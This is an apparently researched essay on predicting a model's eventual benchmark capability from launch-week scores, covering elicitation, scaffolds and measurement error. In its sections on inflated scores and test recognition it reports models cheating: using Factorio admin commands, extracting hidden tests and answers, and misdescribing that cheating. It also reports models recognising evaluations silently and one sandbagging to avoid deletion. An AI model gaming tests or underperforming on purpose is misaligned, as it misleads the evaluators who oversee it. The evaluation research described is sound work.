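# Predicting a model's eventual capabilities from its first weeks after release

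## What is being predicted?

Companies that build AI models test them before release and publish the results on launch day. Outside evaluators and users add many more results over the next few weeks. Most of these results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. As people write better instructions for the model, connect it to other software, let it run for longer or train it further, the best performance anyone eventually gets from it can be well above the early scores. The forecasting problem is to estimate that later performance from the early scores.

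GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July 2026, shows how large the difference can be. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. With the foundation's own test program, the model scored 13.3% on the public games. Without retraining the model, OpenAI's engineers then changed two settings so that it kept its private reasoning from one move to the next and received a summary of older moves instead of losing them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a new score of 38.3% on the same games.

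Mistakes about a model's eventual capabilities matter most when a decision is irreversible. A developer can restrict or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) it has published, because anyone may have copied them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, describes the result as "permanent and widely distributed access". Other decisions are easier to undo but also rely on early results. A company choosing a supplier in the month a model launches has little else to go on. ARC Prize, which publishes its scores no later than 30 days after a model's release, describes its data as a guide to "industry decisions about research, safety, and policy". Some evaluators allow for later gains by keeping a safety margin between measured capability and a danger threshold.

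### The model and what surrounds it

The models discussed here are mostly large language models. A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and computes which token, a short word or part of a word, is likely to come next. Running it repeatedly produces whole answers. The number of tokens is the usual measure of how much work a model did on a task. Training sets the model's billions of weights, which then stay the same until someone trains the model again.

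A snapshot is one fixed set of weights, but a product name can refer to more than one snapshot. Anthropic's *Models overview* from 2025 describes short names for some Claude models that automatically pointed to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release, so the same name could give a customer different weights from one month to the next. From the 4.6 generation on, Anthropic ties each name to a single snapshot and releases any update under a new name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* page lists both a plain name and a dated snapshot, gpt-5.5-2026-04-23. Two scores under one product name are scores for the same model only if the same snapshot produced both.

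On its own, a model only returns text. To get work done with it, someone has to write a program called a scaffold, also often called a harness. The scaffold sends the model a task, then repeatedly reads the reply, carries out any command in it, such as running code, and sends back the result until the task ends. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* includes the tools, the prompt templates and the settings for the randomness of the model's output as parts of a scaffold. The scaffold also manages the context, which is the text in front of the model at a given step and has a maximum length. When the record of a long game exceeds that length, the scaffold can delete the oldest part, replace it with a summary or save it to a file for later. Both of the settings that OpenAI changed affected how the scaffold managed context.

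Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a fairly small amount of data. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the parts of an AI system into layers according to what changes them. Fine-tuning changes the weights and summarising rewrites the context, while notes, stored files and running programs lie outside both. Any customer with access to the model can attempt everything except fine-tuning, because the other methods leave the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning requires a copy of the weights or a developer that sells it as a service, and OpenAI does not offer it for GPT-5.5.

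### A definition of the target

S(w, e, b) is the average score on a given benchmark when someone uses the weights w with the elicitation method e and a budget of b per task. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several techniques, including prompts that encourage the model to split up a task, tools such as a command line, scaffolds, choosing the best of several answers, and groups of model instances that criticise one another. Here e also includes fine-tuning, so w always stands for the weights that the developer released. The budget is usually a number of tokens or a sum of money.

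METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, uses a simpler function, plotting each model's score against spending. It adds that there are many ways to elicit a model and that performance can vary significantly between them. The notation here includes e to account for that variation.

A launch score is one value of the function, S(w, e₀, b₀), measured before release or in roughly the first weeks after it. A snapshot can have several launch scores. OpenAI published the 38.3% twenty days after it released GPT-5.6 Sol, so that figure and the 13.3% are both launch scores, and a forecaster would start from a very different number depending on which one they used.

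Eventual capability is the best score that anyone demonstrates by a stated date T within a stated budget B:

C(T, B) = max S(w, e, b), over all e in E(T) and all b ≤ B

Here E(T) is the set of methods tried on w by date T. The elicitation gap is the difference between a measured score and the best score the same snapshot can reach by any method, including ones nobody has thought of yet. No one can observe that best score, so the difference between C and the launch score gives only a lower bound on the gap at launch. A forecast has to predict C, because people can check its value on date T.

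An invented example shows how much depends on T and B. Suppose one snapshot gets these scores:

| Method | First tried | Score, small budget | Score, large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold used at launch | Month 0 | 30% | 34% |
| Better scaffold | Month 3 | 41% | 58% |
| Fine-tuned version | Month 8 | 49% | 60% |

A prediction can be right or wrong only if it specifies a date and a budget. For example, a prediction of 45% made at launch is too high for month 6 on the small budget (41%), too low for month 12 on the same budget (49%), and far too low for month 6 on the large budget (58%).

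C never falls as T moves later, because methods accumulate, but it can stop rising for reasons unrelated to the weights. If most users move to a newer model after four months, few people keep looking for better methods, and C stays the same. Eventual capability therefore depends partly on how much effort people put into finding those methods.

A common practice, which METR describes, is to raise spending until the score levels off and report that plateau. For some tasks the score never levels off within any sum people are prepared to spend, so the budget B has to be a stated number. Runs can still exceed a stated budget. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run on its unpublished games at $10,000, yet the runs in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* each cost more than $17,000.

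What a model can do also depends on who is using it. AISI points out that malicious users differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power, so some can get more out of the same weights than others. In its guidelines for evaluators, METR sets the target as the capabilities likely to be within reach "with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", because a thief or an employee might fine-tune the model, and a large public will try many approaches that no evaluator could try in advance. Most published scores come from much narrower efforts. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, for example, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used a single scaffold and a deliberately simple procedure, so they call their results a conservative lower bound.

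A benchmark's organisers also have to decide which methods to allow. ARC Prize now reports two kinds of score. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, which makes comparisons between companies fair. Its Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the context-management features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter score is the better starting point for forecasting eventual capability, because users will not limit themselves to a minimal interface.

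### Real and apparent gains

When a later score is higher than the launch score, w, e, b or the measurement has changed. Better prompts and scaffolds change e, while longer runs and more attempts change b. Fine-tuning by outsiders produces new weights, but the convention above treats it as a change in e because it starts from the released snapshot and anyone with that snapshot could do the same. These changes in e and b all count towards eventual capability.

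An improvement that comes from a developer's update does not count as a gain in the original model's capabilities. If a company moves a product name to a new snapshot without telling anyone, customers see a real improvement, but the old weights are no better than before. When a model runs only on the developer's servers, an outsider may have trouble telling such an update from a gain in elicitation. This confusion is very unlikely with weights that people have downloaded.

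Leaked test answers raise a model's score without making it more capable. Answers published after a fixed snapshot was trained can reach it only through a web search during the test, a prompt written by someone who has studied the tasks, or fine-tuning data. To detect leaks, METR suggests looking for long verbatim quotations from existing solutions, or for a model that writes a working program in one go on a task that normally takes rounds of debugging. ARC Prize keeps some of its tasks unpublished but concedes that they may leak slowly, because every test sends them to outside companies' servers.

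Scaffolds written for one benchmark are harder to judge. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, rejects harnesses that "contain knowledge about the benchmark format" and accepts general settings open to every customer. That rule is sensible for a leaderboard but a little too strict for judging eventual capability, because people with real jobs to do will also build specialised tools. A better test is whether the gain holds up on new tasks of the same kind.

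Sometimes a model's score rises because errors in the benchmark are corrected. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the benchmark's automatic grader had rejected correct answers, some over tiny rounding differences and others because the instructions allowed more than one reading. After checking the model's answers by hand, the benchmark's makers marked eight tasks as correct, and they dropped a ninth because its data was no longer online. These changes raised the score even though the model's answers were the same. Many such errors came to light only when strong models got close to full marks, so corrections tend to arrive late, when they look like progress. Regrading the launch run by the corrected rules before comparing it with later runs avoids this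 problem.

A model can also earn points without doing the task. Karten and colleagues describe a run in the factory-building game Factorio in which the model found administrator commands that put materials directly into its machines. It used them despite a recurring instruction not to cheat, then saved the exploit as a reusable skill in the scaffold's memory, which normally helps to raise S legitimately.

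Careless comparisons also create false gains. The Decoder compared OpenAI's 38.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on ARC Prize's leaderboard, but the leaderboard uses unpublished games and OpenAI ran the public ones, so the proper baseline is 13.3%. Luck can also create a false gain. S is an average, so publishing the best of ten test runs overstates it. Picking the best of ten answers counts as part of e only if the scaffold can pick without seeing the answer key.

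### Forecasts that are easy to confuse

A forecast for one snapshot differs from a forecast for the next model. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the pace of AI progress, forecasts later models by tracking the length of task, in human working time, that successive models can complete and projecting the trend forward. Each model is a single point on this trend, so the slope doesn't show how far any one point would move if people kept working with the old weights. AISI suggests that the abilities evaluators can draw out of today's model with effort may be an inexpensive indicator of where later models are heading. This proposal is still about future weights, and a higher score from a new model is not evidence that the old one had hidden ability.

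How widely people will use a model is another separate question. Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* recalls that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026 with almost equal benchmark scores, which didn't show which one to use. By working with the models, users found differences in usability, product fit and behaviour over long tasks. Popularity still affects C indirectly, because a model with more users has more people trying new methods on it. Forecasts of films and songs are mostly about popularity, measured in ticket sales or plays, and the film itself doesn't change during its run.

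## What can tests before release and in launch week measure?

Outside evaluators usually get a new model a few days to a few weeks before the public does. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists the access times that developers and evaluators have disclosed. Miclchen used an AI model to search for them and spot-checked its results. Many models have no disclosed time, so the list may not be typical of the industry.

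| Model | Evaluator | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks of testing, starting 4 weeks before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. Among these cases, only GPT-5 came close to that. Sometimes evaluators with short access produce no result. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, received Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before launch and declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted to develop would have taken too long.

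Evaluators often test a checkpoint, a copy of the weights that the developer saved during training, and it may differ from the model that customers get. OpenAI gave METR an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, for example. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual guardrails), the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex scaffold. OpenAI's lawyers and press office had to approve the report, though METR writes that their review changed none of its conclusions. METR takes no payment for this work but accepts free access and tokens, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR also tests some models after release without the developer's involvement, including several from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

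The evaluator mostly chooses the tools and prompts. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it tried OpenAI's own scaffold but kept its usual one, which seemed to work better. METR also relied on OpenAI's statement, which it did not verify, that the company had shared every technique it knew of for drastically improving performance.

On launch day the developer publishes a system card, a long document that reports the developer's own tests and some of those run by outsiders. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 part by part. The card's topics include biological threats, hacking and resistance to misuse, and it also contains a report from METR on the model's capabilities.

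### What a careful test involves

METR's elicitation guidelines separate development tasks, which evaluators use to improve their set-up, from test tasks, which produce the final score. The evaluators begin with basic fine-tuning, a command line and the best scaffold available. They run the development tasks, read the failures and improve the set-up until they have dealt with every major kind of failure, or with the five most important if new kinds keep appearing. They run the test tasks only after this work is done. If the score on the development tasks is much higher than the score on the test tasks, the evaluators have probably fitted their scaffold too closely to the development tasks.

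METR sorts failures on the test tasks by cause. A failure is spurious if a small fix would remove it on almost any task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, or an answer that the model submits unchecked with most of its budget unused. Evaluators should fix these problems and run the task again, or count the run as a success. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix and stays in the score. The third category is tradeoffs, where a fix for one task would hurt performance on another. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry would cause mistakes on other tasks. Evaluators can either repair tradeoffs during the test or try to fix them in development and accept whatever remains.

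METR says these categories are informed guesses that it has not confirmed by experiment. In its guidelines, it also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. It suggests checking this declaration later, either by having another team try or by comparing the projected performance with what the model eventually achieved. A public record of such checks would be the most direct evidence of how well early scores predict later ones.

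The AISI protocol is closer to a checklist for laboratory work. Researchers establish a baseline, decide what kind of analysis they will do, run a pilot study and keep test answers out of their development material. They try the known prompting techniques until none helps further, and they report failed ideas as well as successful ones so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI acknowledges that elicitation is partly a craft and that methods often transfer poorly between models. A new model may therefore need new methods, and three working days of access leave little time for a pilot study, let alone several rounds of improvement.

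### Three kinds of error

A launch score can differ from the best score the snapshot could reach for three reasons. Sampling error is luck, both in which tasks the evaluators happened to include and in how the model's random choices fell. Set-up error comes from faults in the tasks, the grading or the software, which make the score different from what the chosen method would earn if everything worked as intended. The rest is the elicitation gap, counted here from a correctly measured score. In the notation introduced earlier, S(w, e₀, b₀) is the average score of the launch method in working order. Then

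best score − launch score = elicitation gap + set-up error + sampling error

where

- elicitation gap = best score − S(w, e₀, b₀)
- set-up error = S(w, e₀, b₀) − average score with the faults present
- sampling error = average score with the faults present − launch score

Suppose a snapshot could reach 60% with the best possible method and would average 50% with the launch method. Broken tasks lower that average to 46%, and a lucky run produces a launch score of 48%. The total error is 10 + 4 − 2 = 12 points, but better elicitation could recover only 10 of them. Sampling error and set-up error can be positive or negative, but the elicitation gap can't be negative. The errors also have different remedies. For example, adding tasks reduces sampling error but doesn't fix a weak scaffold.

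### Sampling error and the time horizon

The sampling error of a plain success rate is easy to calculate. If a model succeeds on a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). A score of 60% on 500 tasks therefore has a 95% confidence interval of about 4 percentage points on either side.

METR's main measure, the time horizon, is much less precise. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. To find it, METR gathers tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research and estimates how long each takes a person, mostly by timing contractors. The model then attempts every task, around eight times each according to *METR Time Horizons*. Finally METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

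P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a success probability of one half.

METR used 170 tasks to estimate time horizons for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. The estimated 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, and the 80% horizon was about 30 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.8, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%.

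The 95% range for the 50% horizon is 75 to 350 minutes, nearly a factor of five. Much of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. METR estimates it by repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and refitting the curve. Because every model attempts the same tasks, an unusually easy collection would lengthen all the horizons together. METR's comparison with GPT-5, whose horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes, is therefore more reliable than either number alone. Gains after release should likewise be easier to measure if the same snapshot is tested on the same tasks at launch and a year later.

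The method works less well on stronger models because few of its tasks are long enough. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55. AISI has the same difficulty measuring time horizons for hacking tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even under a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. If a model solves nearly every task in a test at launch, better elicitation later can barely raise its score, so a flat score wouldn't show that the model had reached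 its limit.

### Set-up error

METR looked for faults in its own tasks by reading failed runs from an earlier checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Seven tasks were unfair, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the task required something the model's tools couldn't do. Leaving them out raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by about the same proportion, 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. METR warns that this procedure is heavily biased, because reading only failed runs would miss any fault that gave a model undeserved credit.

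Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks on many companies' models, made a larger correction to its results on SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark consists of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source software projects, and the model has to change the code so that it passes each report's tests. The change log on the group's *SWE-bench Verified* page records that on 12 February 2026 it overhauled the scaffold, the token limits and the environments in which the code runs. When it retested key models, their performance improved significantly.

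Epoch didn't report the size of the improvement in its log, and because it changed several things at once, nobody can say how much came from repairing faults and how much from better elicitation. The earlier scores had understated what the models could do, so anyone who compared an old Epoch score with a new one would have seen a gain after release that came entirely from Epoch's changes to its testing. Epoch's default chart now leaves out the old results, which prevents that mistake. The benchmark itself still has some faults. Epoch has estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks contain errors, and it leaves out 16 that don't run reliably on its computers.

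### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI tested how well it could attack computer systems. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level exercises, each testing a single skill. AISI also used two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an attacker must take over in many steps. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and has 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

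It did not finish the other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI cautioned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because the model got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers. AISI also expected the model to do better with more than the 100 million tokens allowed per attempt.

Soon after its first report, AISI received a newer checkpoint. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a range that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what the best AI can do.

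It is hard to tell from these counts how much the weights had improved. If both checkpoints were equally good at "The Last Ones", a difference at least as large as 3 against 6 would turn up by chance in about 37% of such comparisons (Fisher's exact test). The later checkpoint also did better on "Cooling Tower", which makes a real improvement more likely, but ten attempts per range are too few to measure the size of that improvement.

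Whatever its size, the improvement came from a new checkpoint, so it doesn't count towards the old one's eventual capability. The Decoder reported that Anthropic also gave the newer checkpoint to the organisations using the model. A forecast covering every checkpoint released under the product's name would have needed to allow for that update, but the first checkpoint's scores couldn't have shown how large it would be.

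### Scores that are too high

Broken tasks and weak scaffolds make launch scores too low, but other faults make them too high. A forecaster who always adjusts launch scores upward will therefore sometimes adjust them in the wrong direction.

Automatic grading is a common cause. METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes go into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written code changes for SWE-bench Verified problems. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code. They approved only 68% of the human changes that the projects had already accepted, so METR expressed every result as a share of that baseline. If maintainers approved 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%.

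Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgement than on the tests. Some of the rejected code was only untidy, but some broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem.

METR doesn't take this as proof of a limit on what the models could do, because each had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers normally revise their work after a review. METR expects better prompts and more elicitation to solve many of the remaining problems. So the share of changes that maintainers would accept may have more room to grow after release than the benchmark score. The study covers only three projects and one scaffold, and newer models may do better.

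A score can also overstate the performance ordinary customers get when the tested version differs from the product. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes that tests of hacking ability normally run without the released models' safeguards. This is the right choice for estimating what the weights can do, since someone may find a way past the safeguards, but customers won't get the same performance from the product.

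Leaked answers can inflate even the launch score if they were online before the developer trained the model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites an audit by Balloccu and colleagues of 255 studies that used ChatGPT. The audit found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models in one year. This gave the company a chance to train on the samples but doesn't prove that it did. More simply, a model could look up the answer during the test. Epoch guards against this by cutting off network access and deleting the later history of each software project, which contains the human solution.

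Cheating has become the most serious problem for some evaluations. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used trial submissions to uncover one task's hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Dropping the runs gives 71 hours, with a 95% range from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these estimates robust. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier, counting such runs as successes instead of failures raised the estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

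The problem affects more than one company's models. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat on some of the hacking tasks. AISI could not rely on asking the models afterwards, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI therefore has people read the records of its published evaluations, which takes time that a short access window may not allow.

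### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, and recent models often recognise this. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Evaluators therefore can't rely on a model's output to show that it has recognised a test. More broadly, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests before release, several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

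The main worry about a launch score is that the model might have failed on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. The score would then be too low, and anyone who later got around the behaviour would seem to have discovered a new ability. IAPS, a policy think tank, describes an experiment in which a model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. METR found no sign of sandbagging in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, though it called its evidence weak. METR's guidelines also suggest that evaluators check whether their methods can bring out a hidden ability in a "password-locked" model, which is trained to hide that ability unless the prompt contains a password.

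It is still unclear how often recognizing a test changes a model's result. Anthropic examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2 during its audits and found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction, which forecasters would need to adjust a score for it.

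### Later papers are a poor substitute

Academic papers keep appearing for months after a launch, but they usually test models well behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor audited papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and obtained the full text of 4,766 of them. They compared the model each paper tested with the best one available at the time, using an index from Epoch that combines many benchmarks. In the April 2026 version of the audit, the median paper's model was 10.85 points behind, more than the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the distance was growing by about 5.5 points a year. Price is one reason, because a top reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as a smaller model from the same company.

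This distance mostly reflects which model the researchers chose, so it doesn't measure the elicitation gap of any one snapshot. The audit also didn't repeat any experiments with better methods, but it found that the papers seldom describe their elicitation well enough for others to judge it. Among full texts about models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% stated whether the mode was on. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the evaluation date, so for most of them a reader can't tell whether the result comes from a model's first weeks or much later.

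## How much do better prompts and scaffolds add after release?

The most direct evidence about later gains comes from experiments that changed only the prompt or scaffold and left the model's weights alone. Some produced no measurable improvement, while others raised a score by tens of percentage points. The gain depends heavily on the starting point, since a new scaffold usually adds much more to a score from a minimal interface than to the score the developer published on launch day using its own scaffold.

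### How a score can rise while the weights stay fixed

A language model does about the same amount of computation for each token it produces, so if it has to answer immediately, it can do little work on a problem with several steps. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out the steps first. Each intermediate result then becomes part of the context, and the model can use it in the next step. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) credits the method to a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues. OpenAI had introduced GPT-3 in 2020, so the model's launch scores didn't include gains from what became the best-known way to raise them. Developers have since trained many models to reason in writing by default, and asking for it now adds less.

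Tools can do work that the model does unreliably. For example, a model that makes mistakes in long calculations can write and run a short program instead. Small details of the tools can matter a great deal, especially for weak models. Dettmers (2026) was building a coding agent with small open-weight models, which at first solved none of his tasks. They often got a function's name slightly wrong, so the tool found nothing and the model dropped a sound approach. When he made the scaffold search for the closest existing name, the success rate rose to 7%. It reached 14% after he also made the scaffold add a closing tag that the models sometimes left out. Anthropic similarly changed its file-editing tool to require the full path to a file, because the model sometimes got its current folder wrong.

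Scaffolds can also get a model to check its work, either by running its code and returning any error messages or by prompting it to look for mistakes in its draft and revise it. A related method, program search, has the model write many candidate programs and keeps one that gives the right output on the worked examples. In 2024 this helped GPT-4o with the original ARC-AGI puzzles, where the model has to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case.

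A scaffold can run several copies of a model and take their most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each copy independently picks the right one 60% of the time. A majority of five copies is right about 68% of the time. If each copy is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time. Voting therefore makes the model give its usual answer more consistently, whether that answer is right or wrong.

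Voting works badly for code, because two correct programs are rarely identical. *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write ten candidate fixes for each problem in SWE-bench Verified, along with tests for them. Picking a fix at random scored 45.8%. Picking the fix that passed the most tests scored 53.0%, and letting the model write further tests to choose among the top three scored 57.4%. At least one of the ten fixes was correct for 69.8% of the problems, so this last method captured about half of the possible improvement over a random pick. The run cost about $2,300, or $4.60 per problem.

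### What OpenAI and METR each added to GPT-4

Developers do a lot of elicitation themselves before outsiders see a model. In 2024 METR estimated how much this work had added to GPT-4 and how much more outsiders could add. It used 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming puzzles, server repairs and research questions, and allowed 500,000 tokens for each. With METR's simplest scaffold, the raw pre-trained model solved 5% of the tasks, and the snapshot OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30%.

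METR then tried to improve on that result. It switched to OpenAI's format for calling tools, added tools for browsing and editing files, and had the model propose eight actions at each step. A copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings chose among them. The score rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Only METR's 8 points count as a gain after release, because OpenAI's post-training changed the weights. A public scaffold could even have lowered the score. AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

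These figures could be too high or too low. METR kept some groups of tasks only if an agent using GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one task in the group, which may exaggerate the differences between agents of roughly that strength. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. On the other hand, it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, and it left several obvious techniques untried. It expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

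### Claude 3.5 Sonnet's three scores

The most quoted example of a large elicitation gap is probably Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) got about 33% with their own simple scaffold, compared it with 62.2% from the best public one, and built this contrast into their forecasts. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, cites the same two scores as a gap of roughly 30 points. However, Anthropic released two snapshots named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, and both have a published score of about 33%.

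Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports 33.4% for the June snapshot and 49.0% for the October one, both with Anthropic's scaffold. With their own scaffold, Pimpale and colleagues measured 26.9% for the June snapshot and 33% for the October one.

The 62.2% came from CodeStory, which makes a programming assistant called Aide. AI Agent Index's *Aide* confirms that the company's record used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost certainly the October snapshot. When Anthropic released that snapshot, it wrote that the previous record was 45% and that no model had yet passed 50%, so CodeStory's result must be later.

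The table adds other results for the October snapshot. The OpenHands, AutoCodeRover and Agentless results are leaderboard entries that Johnson and Helm (2026) collected in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*.

| Snapshot | Scaffold | Date of result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Pimpale and colleagues | Published 2025 | 26.9% |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Published October 2024 | 33.4% |
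| October 2024 | Pimpale and colleagues | Published 2025 | 33.1% |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | 22 October 2024 (launch) | 49.0% |
| October 2024 | OpenHands | 29 October 2024 | 53.0% |
| October 2024 | AutoCodeRover | 8 November 2024 | 46.2% |
| October 2024 | Agentless | 2 December 2024 | 50.8% |
| October 2024 (almost certainly) | CodeStory | By end of 2024 | 62.2% |
| October 2024 | CodeMonkeys | January 2025 | 57.4% |

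The October snapshot scored 49.0% at release, and the best later scaffold added 13.2 points within about ten weeks. The remaining 16 points of the gap are the difference between a weak scaffold and a good one that existed at launch. One likely reason is that Pimpale and colleagues' scaffold stopped after 50 messages, while Anthropic let the model continue until it finished or ran out of context. Some tasks took more than 100 turns.

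A weak scaffold can also hide an improvement in the weights. Moving from the June snapshot to the October one added about 6 points with the simple scaffold but almost 16 with Anthropic's.

The leaderboard entries don't always distinguish the two causes. An agent from the software company EPAM rose from 39.6% on 29 October 2024 to 55.4% on 12 December. Its entries name only "claude-3-5-sonnet", so part of the gain could have come from switching to the newer snapshot.

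Later scaffolds added less to Claude Sonnet 4 than to the October snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 4's launch entry, on 22 May 2025 with Anthropic's scaffold, scored 72.4%. The best later entry that names the model in Johnson and Helm's list is EPAM's, which scored 76.8% on 4 August, a gain of 4.4 points in about eleven weeks. The gain is also smaller when measured by the odds of success (successes per failure), which takes into account that gains are harder to make near the top of the scale. The odds rose by 26% for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 71% for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet snapshot. The list includes only systems with complete public records, so it may leave out a better result.

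Large differences between scaffolds still appear with newer models on other benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, and each system attempts every task five times. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% with a basic scaffold, Terminus 2, and 81.8% with another, ForgeCode. Johnson and Helm's table doesn't date these entries, so the 19-point difference between scaffolds may not be a gain over time.

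### Olympiad proofs and puzzle games

Some of the largest recent gains come from checking and revising mathematical proofs. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a scaffold that has a model write a proof, look for errors in it and correct them. With this scaffold, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It had scored 31.6% in an earlier evaluation, which also used a technique to boost performance at run time. Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five problems with the scaffold too, compared with earlier scores of 21.4% and 38.1%.

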